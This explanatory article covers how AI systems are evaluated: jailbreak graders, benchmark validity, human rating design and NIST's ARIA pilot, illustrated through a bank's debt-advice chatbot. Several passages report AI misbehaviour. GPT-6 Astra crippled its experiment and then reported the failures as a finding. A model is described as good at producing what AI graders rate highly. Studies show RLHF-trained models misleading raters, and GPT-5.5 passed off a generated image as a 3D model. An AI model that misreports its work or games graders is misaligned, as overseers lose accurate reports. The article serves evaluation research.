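Researchers who study attacks on language models have built several graders, usually testing each on different data. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, ran six of them on the same two sets of human-labelled responses. Five of the six need a general language model, and Mu used the same model for all five. The harder set contains 330 responses, none of them outright refusals, and people had judged 73 of them to be successful attacks. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

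| Grader | Accuracy | Real successes found, of 73 | False alarms, of 257 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JADES | 95.2% | 67 | 10 | 0.86 |
| StrongREJECT | 93.0% | 65 | 15 | 0.80 |
| JailbreakBench | 85.5% | 55 | 30 | 0.60 |
| A program that always answers "failed" | 77.9% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

JailbreakBench's accuracy looks respectable until one compares it with the last row. Over a third of the successes it reported were false alarms.

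The two best graders divide the task into smaller questions. JADES splits a harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores how well the response answers each one. StrongREJECT first checks for a refusal, then rates how specific and convincing the response is. JailbreakBench, by contrast, uses a single overall verdict. The bank could also divide its grading into smaller questions by replacing "Is this advice complete?" with a question about each step the customer needs.

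JADES also came first on the other set, but its developers created that set, so the labels may reflect their idea of a successful attack. Its lead on the harder set, which a rival grader's developers created, is better evidence. Both sets are in English and fairly small. Even JADES has a false-positive rate of about 4%, which is too high for measuring rare failures.

### Errors that build up before grading

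Correcting the grader fixes errors only in the last stage of a test. Caban's August 2026 analysis of agent evaluations also identifies two earlier stages, writing the tasks and simulating the customer. If the three stages keep 70%, 80% and 75% of the valid information, the whole test keeps at most 42% (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75).

Caban presents this limit as conceptual, not as a proven theorem, and the limit assumes that the stages fail independently. It would be wrong to multiply a benchmark score by 0.42, because errors can offset each other. A task that an agent can pass by doing nothing raises scores, while an unrealistic simulated customer may lower them. Caban could not calculate the product for any benchmark examined, because none had a suitable measurement of the grading stage.

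The errors can also be larger for some groups of people than for others. In one study that Caban cites, simulated customers differed from real ones by 11.7% for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Even a perfect grader would not correct that, so the bank would have to compare simulated conversations with real ones from each group of customers.

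### When automated grading is worth using

Automated graders can be much more consistent than their reputation suggests. Six of the eight typed decision models in Lukassen and colleagues' tests repeated over 99.7% of their verdicts, and the 2026 language models repeated 91% to 98% on the same questions. With an automated grader, a team can find out within minutes, for a few dollars, whether today's chatbot is better than yesterday's.

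AutoMetrics, which Ryan and colleagues released in December 2025, can build a grader from fewer than 100 human ratings, such as a thumbs up or down. A language model proposes criteria that might explain the ratings, and the program adds suitable metrics from a collection of 48. A regression then weights the criteria and metrics to match the ratings as closely as possible. Across five tasks, including travel planning and writing product descriptions, the resulting scores had up to 33.4% higher correlation with human ratings than those of an ordinary language-model grader.

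The correlations were still modest. With the better of two models, they ranged from 0.15 to 0.38 on Kendall's scale, where 1 means the grader and the people rank the outputs identically. At 0.38, the grader orders about 69% of pairs the way people do, ignoring ties. With the other model, the correlation on travel plans was about zero, which was worse than the ordinary grader's.

Whether a grader saves human work depends on the task as well as the model. Lee and colleagues compared the correction formula with a direct estimate from the same human labels. A grader that is equally good at recognising right and wrong answers must be correct more than about 85% of the time before the formula can do better. None of the seven graders they tested on a benchmark of human preferences was good enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on another benchmark. The bank can check whether its grader would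 save work by running a pilot of a few hundred labels, which it needs for validation anyway.

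## Deciding which findings need human judgement

Even a well-validated grader is the wrong tool for some findings. Automated scoring is enough when four things are true:

1. People agree on the definition of what the grader is counting.
2. Somebody has measured the grader's error rates on cases like these.
3. A wrong verdict does little harm.
4. The test resembles real use.

An automated finding needs human review unless people agree on the right answer, the grader has been tested, a wrong verdict would do little harm, and the data come from real use. Suppose a program checks the payment date in every letter that a bank's chatbot drafts and finds that 2% are wrong. The bank can act on that figure without anyone reading the letters, because nobody disputes the right date, the bank has tested the program on several hundred letters, a wrong verdict would only lead to a phone call, and the letters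 went to real customers. If a grader instead reports that 2% of test conversations contained harmful advice, all four conditions may fail.

The conditions apply to each finding separately. An evaluator can report the loan program's 80% accuracy without further judgement if the repayment records are sound, but a person needs to judge whether its 12-point gap in approval rates is acceptable, because people define fairness differently.

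Human judgement doesn't always require reading outputs. When a definition is disputed, a person only has to settle it once, and the grader can then continue with new instructions. But if a customer may lose their home because of what the chatbot told them, a person has to read that conversation.

### Contested standards

Suppose the chatbot advises a customer to take out a second loan at a lower rate to pay off the first. The bank's credit team calls this good advice, and a debt charity calls it harmful. If a grader matches the credit team's labels perfectly, then by the charity's standard it will be wrong about every such case. The bank has to choose which standard to use and state whose it is.

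Research proposals are an extreme case, since it may take years to learn which of two ideas was better. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether language models can pick the AI safety proposal that experienced researchers prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals. Ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which the same researcher scored the two at least two points apart with strong confidence.

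Other researchers' scores agreed with these labels an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed on 60% of the 92 pairs, a borderline result because guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%. No other model, including later releases such as Claude Opus 5, did clearly better than chance.

Some of the models' errors had little to do with research. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability of preferring one by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to.

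The researchers often disagreed as well. Before the discussions, their preferences matched those of other researchers 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Baig and colleagues raised this to 68% by counting only preferences in which a researcher was highly confident after discussion, but fewer than a fifth of the comparisons qualified. The 77% therefore applies to unusually clear cases, and one expert's opinion on an ordinary pair is weak evidence.

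Both the researchers and Fable 5 might do better with more effort. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. The commenter also objected that Fable 5 did little reasoning and could not search the web. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it was allowed to reason more.

### Severity and context

An agent that moves $40 between a customer's own accounts without permission may break the same rule as one that sends $40 to a stranger. Severity weights can distinguish the two, but someone must first decide how serious each kind of violation is.

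Context can change whether an answer is correct. "You can stop paying this" may be correct advice about a debt that is too old for a court to enforce, but disastrous advice about a mortgage. If the kind of debt is recorded only in the customer's file, a grader that has only the conversation can't reliably grade the advice.

NIST suggests looking beyond averages for places where failures are concentrated and could do serious harm. If the chatbot's advice is wrong for 1% of all customers but 10% of those facing eviction, the average doesn't show the higher error rate among the people with the most to lose. A program can calculate both rates, but someone who knows the work has to think of checking that group separately.

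### Work that passes its tests but isn't good enough

A test checks only what someone wrote it to check. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) measured how much this matters for code. Maintainers decide which changes go into an open-source project. METR had four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified review 296 changes that five AI models had written to solve 95 of the benchmark's problems. Most of the changes had passed the benchmark's automatic tests. METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each one.

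METR also included 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68 to allow for strict or inconsistent reviewing. Even after this adjustment, the models' acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points below their pass rate on the tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed.

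The adjustment is uncertain. With only 47 human-written changes, their true acceptance rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, and METR's confidence intervals don't account for this uncertainty. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's changes, the adjusted figure is 50%, but it could be anywhere from 42% to 62%. There is clearly still a gap, since it was 35 points without any adjustment.

The maintainers' reasons for rejecting changes are as useful as their verdicts. Some changes didn't solve the problem, some broke other code, and some worked but were badly written or ignored the project's standards. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the acceptance rate hardly rose, but many changes went from failing the tests to having only stylistic faults. A manager who saw only the acceptance rate would miss this progress.

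METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each model had one attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after feedback, and the newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025. Tests can also reject working code, as OpenAI found in its audits of coding benchmarks. METR found this in only one of the 27 problems it checked, but with such a small sample the true share could be nearly 20%.

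Some evaluators rely on people's verdicts alone. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 real freelance projects, such as product designs, animated adverts and floor plans. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Reviewers compare an AI agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The researchers first tried detailed checklists but found that work could meet the listed requirements and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design.

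The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects in October 2025. By November 2026 the best agent was Claude Fable 5.2, which succeeded on 41.3%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each succeeded on about 21%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Some of the rise probably comes from better working conditions, because the agents in later tests had professional software, up to 24 hours per project and a second agent to criticise their drafts.

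Scale Labs, which runs the reviews, reports that reviewers agreed on 94.4% of verdicts. This is weak evidence that the early verdicts were reliable, because two reviewers who each accepted a random 2.5% of the work would agree 95% of the time. Good reviewers also can't make up for unrealistic tasks. Brand and Burnham point out in *What do economic value benchmarks tell us?* that these projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, so a high score would not mean that AI could do a whole freelance job.

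Partial credit can make unacceptable work look nearly finished. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models tasks from their own research organisation, Epoch AI. The leading models met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if an employee had submitted it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) later tested six models, including those two, and found that they still fell short of the standard for employees.

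However, the division between human and automated work changes over time. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. The bank could treat routine letters the same way once its staff no longer find anything to correct in them.

### Failures of a new kind

People can validate a grader only on failures they have already seen. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an attempt to replace the reviewers on the Remote Labor Index with an AI agent. The agent opened both pieces of work and judged whether a client would accept the AI's version. Its developers adjusted it to match people's overall verdicts on four earlier models, then tested it on two newer ones.

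| Models | Accepted by people | Accepted by the automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

One project required a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 submitted a good-looking picture, but had made it with an image generator. The 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. A reviewer can discover this only by opening the 3D file in the right software and inspecting it, which AI agents still do unreliably.

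The automated judge ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did (a correlation of 0.90). It could therefore help a developer see whether a new version is better than the last one, but not whether the model's work is good enough to sell.

GPT-6 Astra made a subtler mistake in Hong and colleagues' tests. While running a pilot experiment on other models, it set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A grader that checked only whether the report stated a finding and supported it with data might well have passed the report.

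The bank should therefore have someone read a sample of conversations every time it changes the model and look for anything wrong. If readers only fill in last year's checklist, they may repeat the grader's mistake.

### Effects on users

An expert reading a transcript can tell whether the advice was right, but not whether the customer understood it or was too ashamed to continue. To find that out, the bank has to observe its customers. It could randomly offer some the chatbot and others a human adviser, then compare how many in each group are keeping to a repayment plan three months later.

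Users may dislike a system that scores very well. In a commentary on GPT-6.2 Astra, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wants, and that most feedback has been negative. Mowshowitz also finds it very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. This is one commentator's reading of user feedback, and dissatisfied users may be more likely to post their opinions. But if the description is right, an AI grader would be a particularly bad way to find the problem.

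### A review plan for 10,000 conversations

The bank's grader flagged 1,200 of 10,000 conversations for incomplete advice. The bank estimates that about 744 of these flags were correct and that the grader missed about 131 real failures among the other 8,800 conversations. Reading all 10,000 conversations at three minutes each would take 500 hours. The plan below takes 40 hours if 150 of the flags concern serious matters, such as court papers or evictions.

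| Conversations | Number | How many people read | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, grave | 150 | All 150 | Help the customers affected and fix the cause |
| Flagged, other | 1,050 | 150 at random | Estimate how many flags are right |
| Not flagged | 8,800 | 500 at random | Estimate how many failures the grader missed |

The readers should get the 800 conversations in mixed order, without the grader's verdicts. If they confirm 100 of the grave flags and 92 of the 150 other flags they read, the 61% rate for the other flags suggests about 644 real failures among all 1,050 of them.

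The sample of 500 unflagged conversations should contain about seven missed failures (500 × 131 / 8,800 = 7.4). If the readers find seven, the estimate for all 8,800 is 7 / 500 × 8,800, or about 123. The estimated total for the three groups is then 867 failures, a rate of 8.7%, with a 95% interval of roughly 7.5% to 10%. If the bank had picked all 800 conversations at random from the full 10,000, the interval would be about 1.6 times as wide and most of the grave flags would go unread.

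Seven is a small number to extrapolate from, so the true number of missed failures could be from about 50 to 250. A sample of 100 would be much less reliable, with a more than one in five chance of containing no missed failures. If the readers find 15 or more missed failures in the 500, the grader has probably become less accurate, because chance alone would produce that result only about 1% of the time.

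The sample shows roughly how many failures the grader missed, but it won't find most of them. If ten of the 131 are grave, there is a better than even chance that the sample includes none of them. The bank can also search the unflagged conversations for words such as "court" and "eviction" and read all the matches. Reading 300 matches would take another 15 hours. The bank shouldn't use the failures it finds this way to estimate the number across all 8,800 conversations, because the matches aren't a random sample.

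### Combined scores and trade-offs

Managers often want a single score for a system. Averaging its scores for different properties can hide a weak one, but the more basic problem is that the person who designs the formula makes choices that someone else should make.

Suppose the bank compares its current loan program with a version that loosens the cut-off for group B to equalise approval rates. It calculates a "trustworthiness score" for each by averaging accuracy and fairness, both on a scale from 0 to 100. It can measure fairness as the ratio of the two groups' approval rates, either among all applicants or among creditworthy ones.

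| | Current program | Looser cut-off for group B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 78.8% |
| Ratio of approval rates, all applicants | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Ratio of approval rates, creditworthy applicants | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Combined score, using all applicants | 79 | 89 |
| Combined score, using creditworthy applicants | 90 | 83 |

Either program can get the better score, depending on which ratio an analyst puts into the formula. The score also leaves out the fact that, with the looser cut-off, the bank would lend to 48 more creditworthy people in group B and to 72 more people who will default. A director who saw only the score of 89 would probably approve the change without considering the trade-off between those two numbers.

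A combined score can hide the fact that the lower-ranked model is better at a particular task, even when nobody disputes the results that went into the score. The Epoch Capabilities Index merges results from many benchmarks. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the overall index but trails it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. A company that wanted a programming assistant and looked only at the overall index would choose the model that is weaker at software engineering.

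Piorkowski, Hind and Richards (2022), in *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments*, expect that organisations will need summary scores, and set conditions for them. A score should be understandable to its intended reader, come with an account of how each metric contributed, and be calculated in a way that reflects what matters in the particular use. These conditions would improve most dashboards, but explaining the weights clearly doesn't make them right. Piorkowski and colleagues also count more than 70 fairness metrics to choose from.

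A better summary for the bank would list each property's result beside its minimum and mark any that fall short. A strong result for privacy then can't make up for an unacceptable one for safety. If two versions pass every minimum, the report should describe the difference in numbers of people, as with the 48 and the 72.

The law already settles some of these choices, such as whether a US lender may use separate cut-offs for different races. For the rest, the developers should supply the figures, and a named executive with the power to delay the launch should decide. The executive should first hear from people on both sides of the trade-off, in this case creditworthy applicants whom the bank turns away and borrowers who have defaulted. NIST also advises organisations to check that the people who oversee testing have enough independence, standing and resources, all of which a reviewer who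 reports to the sales director may lack.

The same executive has to decide whether to accept the risk that remains after testing. Suppose the chatbot still gives incomplete advice in 8.7% of conversations. Fixing this would take three months, and until then customers would wait two weeks to see a human adviser. Accepting the failure rate and waiting for the fix will both harm some people, and tests can't measure how much harm is acceptable. The executive should write down the failure rate they accepted, their reasons and the result that would make them reconsider.

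### When people are the worse judges

People who favour automated scoring have good evidence that human review is slow and inconsistent. The TASTE ratings took about 90 hours of researchers' time and produced only 92 usable pairs. METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human-written changes that their own projects had accepted, although they thought those changes were on average 90% of the way to being acceptable.

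A model can also be better than the experts. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models design experiments and draw conclusions from them on eight AI research problems. A separate AI agent ran each experiment, so the models didn't have to write the code. Sherburn scored the models by how much computing they needed to match the best human expert's result on each problem. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost per run.

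This is consistent with the poor results on TASTE, because TasteVal is scored on measured results for a problem that someone has already chosen, while TASTE is scored on agreement with experts about which proposal is better. A model with better judgement than the experts would still be marked wrong on TASTE wherever it disagreed with them.

The case for leaving people out is therefore strongest when later events show which decisions were right, as loan repayment does. In the earlier illustration, loan officers would have been right more often if they had never overruled the program. If the bank found this in practice, it should stop asking officers to second-guess ordinary cases and have them investigate appeals, unusual applications and errors in the records.

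The argument is much weaker when the question is how to define a disputed term or whether to accept a risk, because no later event will show which answer was correct. Slow or inconsistent reviewers are a reason to give people fewer cases and more time for each. When the correct answers are known, the bank can decide between its reviewers and its grader by giving both the same few hundred past cases and comparing their errors.

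## Running a human evaluation and checking its quality

People's ratings contain errors too, so a human evaluation needs as much planning as an automated one. Suppose the bank has a new version of its debt-advice chatbot and wants to know whether it leaves out necessary steps less often than the current version. It could run the evaluation as follows:

1. State the question and the decision that depends on it. "Is the new version better?" is too vague to rate. "Does the new version less often leave out a step that the customer needs?" is specific enough, and the bank will launch the new version if the answer is yes.

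2. Choose raters who can answer the question. Debt advisers can tell whether a step is missing. Ordinary customers usually can't, but only they can show whether the advice is clear to them. People who have been through an eviction may notice that an answer is humiliating when advisers would not.

3. Write a rubric and pilot it. A good rubric lists the necessary steps for each kind of debt, gives examples of answers that pass and fail, and lets raters say "can't tell". Three advisers could try it on 50 conversations, discuss their disagreements, revise it and test it on 50 new ones.

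4. Hide which version produced each conversation. The bank should also remove any formatting that only one version uses, then ask raters at the end to guess the version. If they are right much more than half the time, the hiding failed.

5. Mix the two versions together and give each rater a different random order.

6. Set the sample size before anyone starts rating.

7. Have raters work separately, and measure their agreement with a statistic such as Cohen's kappa before they discuss anything.

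8. Decide in advance how to handle disagreements. If two advisers disagree about a court deadline, a third can look it up. If they disagree about whether a second loan is harmful, the bank should keep both verdicts.

9. Report all of it, including who the raters were, how the bank recruited and paid them, the rubric, the agreement and any ratings it threw out.

### How many ratings are enough

Suppose the current chatbot fails in 8% of conversations and the bank hopes the new version fails in 5%. Power is the chance that a test will detect a difference that really exists. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the number of ratings for each version is:

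n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With failure rates of 0.05 and 0.08, this gives 7.85 × 0.1211 / 0.0009, or roughly 1,060 ratings per version. At three minutes each, the ratings for both versions would take about 106 hours. Distinguishing a 5% failure rate from a 10% rate takes about 430 ratings per version, but distinguishing 5% from 6% takes more than 8,000.

The ratings must cover 1,060 different conversations, because repeated ratings of the same conversation are not independent. Each rater should judge the same number of conversations from each version, so that a strict rater doesn't make one version look worse.

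Rating errors further increase the number of ratings needed. If raters notice 80% of the real failures and wrongly fail 3% of the good conversations, the two versions will appear to fail 6.9% and 9.2% of the time. The bank would then need about 2,160 ratings per version, so improving the rubric could save more work than hiring more raters.

### What low agreement means

Low agreement can come from careless raters, a vague rubric or real differences in values. The bank can tell these causes apart by including a few repeated conversations and a few with obvious faults, and by asking raters to give a short reason for each verdict.

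| Cause | What the bank would see | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Careless raters | The same person gives different verdicts on a repeated conversation and misses obvious faults | Retrain or replace those raters |
| Vague rubric | Each person is consistent, but their reasons show that they read the rubric differently | Rewrite it and test it on new conversations |
| Different values | Each person is consistent and reads the rubric the same way, but verdicts differ between groups, such as bank staff and charity workers | Report each group's results separately |

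A further test for the last cause is to ask both groups to rate the same conversations by the charity's written standard. If they now agree, they understand the conversations in the same way and differ only about which standard is right. Training won't resolve that disagreement. If it appears to, the charity workers may just have learned to give the bank's answer.

Several causes can operate at once. It makes sense to check for carelessness first, because careless ratings can hide a pattern between groups.

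### Averages and minority views

Suppose the chatbot sometimes jokes about bankruptcy. One rater in ten has been bankrupt and finds the joke humiliating, while nobody else minds. If three randomly chosen raters vote on each conversation containing the joke, the majority will object less than 3% of the time. With eleven raters the figure falls to about 0.03%, so adding raters makes the majority vote more likely to hide the objection.

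Average scores have the same weakness. If 90% of raters give the joking version 4.5 out of 5 and the other 10% give it 1.5, its average is 4.2, which is higher than the average for a plain version that everyone rates 4.0.

The bank should therefore publish the spread of scores and the results for each group it has reason to think will differ. A general sample of 200 people would include only about 20 who had been bankrupt, so the bank may need to recruit more of them. It can then give their scores less weight when calculating a figure for all customers.

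### How raters go wrong

People tend to like answers that agree with them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict in their own lives with an AI model. Participants rated flattering responses as higher in quality, even though those responses made them less willing to repair the conflict. Customers rating a bank's chatbot might likewise give it higher scores for telling them that their debts were not their fault. Raters who judge someone else's conversation have less reason to favor flattering answers.

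Fluent answers can also persuade people who lack the time or skill to check them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found that training a model on human approval didn't make it better at its tasks, but raters with a few minutes per answer accepted a larger share of its wrong answers. That share rose by about 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming problems. The bank can test its own raters by deleting a necessary step from each of 40 good answers. If they notice 30 of the 40 gaps, their detection rate is 75%, with a 95% interval of roughly 60% to 86%. If the rate is too low, they may need more time, reference material or smaller questions, or the bank may need more specialised raters.

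Fatigue is easy to detect when the order is random. Suppose 20 raters mark 8% of the first 50 conversations they each see as failures, but only 5% of their last 50. Because the order is random, both sets should contain about the same share of real failures, so the raters have probably become tired or more lenient. That drop is as large as the improvement the bank hopes to find. If everyone had rated the current chatbot first and the new one second, the bank would have mistaken fatigue for a better chatbot. Shorter sessions reduce fatigue, and mixing the versions spreads the remaining effect evenly between them.

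Raters may also differ from the people whose judgement matters. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 experts who had run experiments on how AI affects people's performance. One had studied legal work using law students, because practising lawyers cost too much. Most of the studies recruited whoever was easiest to reach, through partner organisations, social media or direct invitations. Before relying on a convenient group, the bank could have that group and a few of the people whose judgement matters rate some of the same conversations, then compare their verdicts.

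Some raters hand the work to an AI system. Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues estimated in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that 33% to 46% of online workers had used a language model for a summarising task. The usual attention checks may not catch this. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), Sean Westwood built an AI survey-taker that passed 99.8% of them. For important ratings, it is safer to use people the bank knows, working under supervision.

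### AI assistance for raters

An AI assistant can help raters with long or technical outputs by pointing out possible faults. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI tested this on code. People working with an AI critic found about as many bugs as the critic did alone, but reported fewer bugs that didn't exist.

The main risk is that the assistant and the rater will miss the same things. Suppose raters notice 75% of incomplete answers and an assistant notices 70%. If their misses are unrelated, together they could notice 92.5% (1 − 0.25 × 0.30). If the assistant finds only failures the raters would have found anyway, the total stays at 75%. It could fall to 70% if raters stop checking the answers themselves.

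An assistant built on the same model as the chatbot is particularly likely to share its mistakes, so the bank should use one built on a different model. Raters should record a verdict before they see the assistant's comments and another afterwards. Comparing the two verdicts on the answers with deleted steps shows whether the assistant improves raters' judgements and how often it leads them to abandon a correct verdict.

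### NIST's ARIA pilot

NIST's Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI programme (ARIA) combines several kinds of human evidence. Five organisations submitted seven applications to its pilot, according to the pilot report, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025, NIST AI 700-2). The applications worked on three everyday tasks that represented more serious risks. Withholding TV plot twists represented protecting private or dangerous information. Planning meals around someone's diet represented the risks of personalisation, such as harmful bias, and planning a trip represented the risk of confident false statements.

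NIST tested the applications at three levels:

- Model testing used fixed prompts, such as a request for a hamburger recipe that suits someone with a nut allergy.
- In red teaming, people tried to make the application break its rules. It could do so by giving out forbidden information or by withholding permitted information.
- In field testing, people used the application for their own purposes until they felt they had what they needed.

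Red teamers and field testers then filled in questionnaires. Separately, trained annotators judged the conversations. *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* (Schwartz, Waters and colleagues, 2024) describes the safeguards. The interface hid which application each tester was using. Annotators had to pass a test before starting, and several of them judged each conversation. NIST didn't tell them which level a conversation came from, though they could sometimes guess because an attack is often obvious. NIST also told them to judge only what was in the conversation and not to speculate about the user's intentions.

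*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) describes how NIST combined the results for three of the applications, using 19 field testers, 51 red teamers and 196 annotated sessions. NIST converted every answer to a 0–10 scale, where a higher score means more risk that the application is not valid and reliable. It then averaged the annotators' and testers' scores at each of the three levels and used the highest level score as the overall score.

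| | Travel planning | TV summaries | Meal planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing, annotators | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming, annotators | 3.52 | 3.75 | 3.74 |
| Red teaming, testers | 2.24 | 3.34 | 3.05 |
| Field testing, annotators | 3.06 | 3.58 | 3.56 |
| Field testing, testers | 1.67 | 5.00 | 2.03 |
| Overall score | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

The columns don't provide a reliable ranking of the applications, because each did a different task and the scores have no confidence intervals. The rows are more informative. The meal planner's overall score comes entirely from the fixed prompts, and Greenberg and colleagues note that the high scores behind it came from small samples. Averaging the three levels would have given 4.2. People who used the meal planner for their own meals reported few problems. They may have missed faults that the annotators saw, or the fixed prompts may have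 been unlike real requests.

For the TV application, field testers were less satisfied than the annotators, but their score for seeing spoilers was zero. The annotators' score for broken rules in the same sessions was 3.26. Both scores could be right, because someone who hasn't watched a series may not recognise a spoiler, and the annotators also counted permitted information that the application withheld. A study that used only one group would have missed part of the problem.

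Across the whole pilot, seven annotators made 1,582 annotations of 508 conversations. NIST (2025) lists 964 answers to the question of whether an application broke its rules. Of these, 185 were yes, 445 were no, 111 were marked as "can't tell", and 223 had no verdict because of an earlier answer. The violation rate is 29% among the clear verdicts and 19% among all 964 answers. In a smaller "calibrated" set of 267 verdicts, it is 18%. Anyone quoting a rate from the pilot should therefore say which answers it includes.

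After the testing, NIST chose which questions would count towards the validity score, so the results could have influenced the choice. In future rounds it intends to match the questions to the concept while designing the evaluation. It is also working on measures of uncertainty, which matter a lot with only 19 field testers. Even a random sample of 19 would have a 14% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up a tenth of the population.

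### Randomised studies with and without AI

ARIA shows what happens when people use an application, but not what they would have achieved without it. To learn that, researchers randomly give some people access to AI and compare their results with those of people without it. They often call the difference "uplift", though it can be negative. NIST is writing guidance on such studies. Its *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a first public draft, SP 2400-801, on 24 November, with comments due by 22 February. The "SI" in the title means AI.

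Suppose the bank randomly offers customers either the chatbot or its existing self-help website, and checks after three months how many are keeping to a repayment plan. If half of the website group are, the bank needs about 605 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 58% in the chatbot group. Most existing studies are much smaller. The 16 that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their experts had a median of 110 participants. A study of that size, with 55 people in each group, would usually detect a rise from 37% to 63% but miss one from 45% to 55%.

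Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, organise the design around four kinds of validity. For the bank, they raise these questions:

- Construct validity: is keeping to a repayment plan a good measure of being helped?
- Internal validity: did the chatbot cause the difference?
- Statistical conclusion validity: could the difference be due to chance?
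- External validity: would the result hold for other customers?

Kelly and colleagues add a fifth principle, which covers transparency, repeatability and verification.

As with explanations, the bank should measure what customers do as well as what they say. In METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), 16 developers worked on 246 tasks, and the researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. The developers took 19% longer with AI but afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, but a survey alone would have wrongly found that AI sped the developers up.

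AI worsens several familiar problems with experiments. One is that people in the comparison group can open a public chatbot on their phones, which is much easier than obtaining an experimental drug. Suppose 20% of the website group do this and benefit as much as they would from the bank's chatbot, while 25% of the chatbot group never use the chatbot they were given. The measured benefit would shrink from 8 points to 4.4, and the bank would need about 2,010 people in each group instead of 605.

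Paskov and colleagues' experts suggest monitoring, restricted laptops and an "amnesty" that lets participants admit to breaking the rules without a penalty. Some also remove rule-breakers from the results, but this can create a new bias, because people who seek out forbidden help may be more desperate or more skilled than the rest. For its main result, the bank should keep all participants in their assigned groups, and it should report the result without rule-breakers separately.

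The AI system may also change during the study. One expert found that the same model had begun to refuse more requests and that the earlier version was no longer available. The bank should ask its provider to keep the version unchanged for the whole study. If the provider can't, the bank should enrol both groups over the same period and record every change it learns of.

Participants also differ in how well they use AI, so the bank should ask about their experience first and randomise beginners and regular users separately. Participants will know when they are using a chatbot, and their expectations may affect how hard they try. The bank can still avoid telling the staff who decide whether someone has kept to a plan which group that person was in.

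Even a well-run study gives a result for one system, one group of people and one period. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined conversations from a 2025 laboratory experiment with beginners. The models had often given wrong advice, so the beginners' lack of practical skill was not the only obstacle. Models from 2026 gave better advice, so the original result may no longer hold. The bank should keep its conversations too, to find out why the chatbot helped or failed.

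A cheaper option is to randomise a launch that would happen in stages anyway. If the bank can serve only half its branches at first, it can choose that half by lottery and compare it with the branches still waiting. Customers at one branch tend to resemble each other, so randomising branches requires more people than randomising individuals.

### Consent and protection of participants

Schwartz and colleagues explain that NIST requires approval from its research protections office before ARIA enrols anyone. NIST also plans to anonymise the conversations before publishing them. Removing names may not be enough for the bank, since a customer's town, illness and employer could together identify them. The bank should ask for separate permission to publish conversations and have someone read each one before release.

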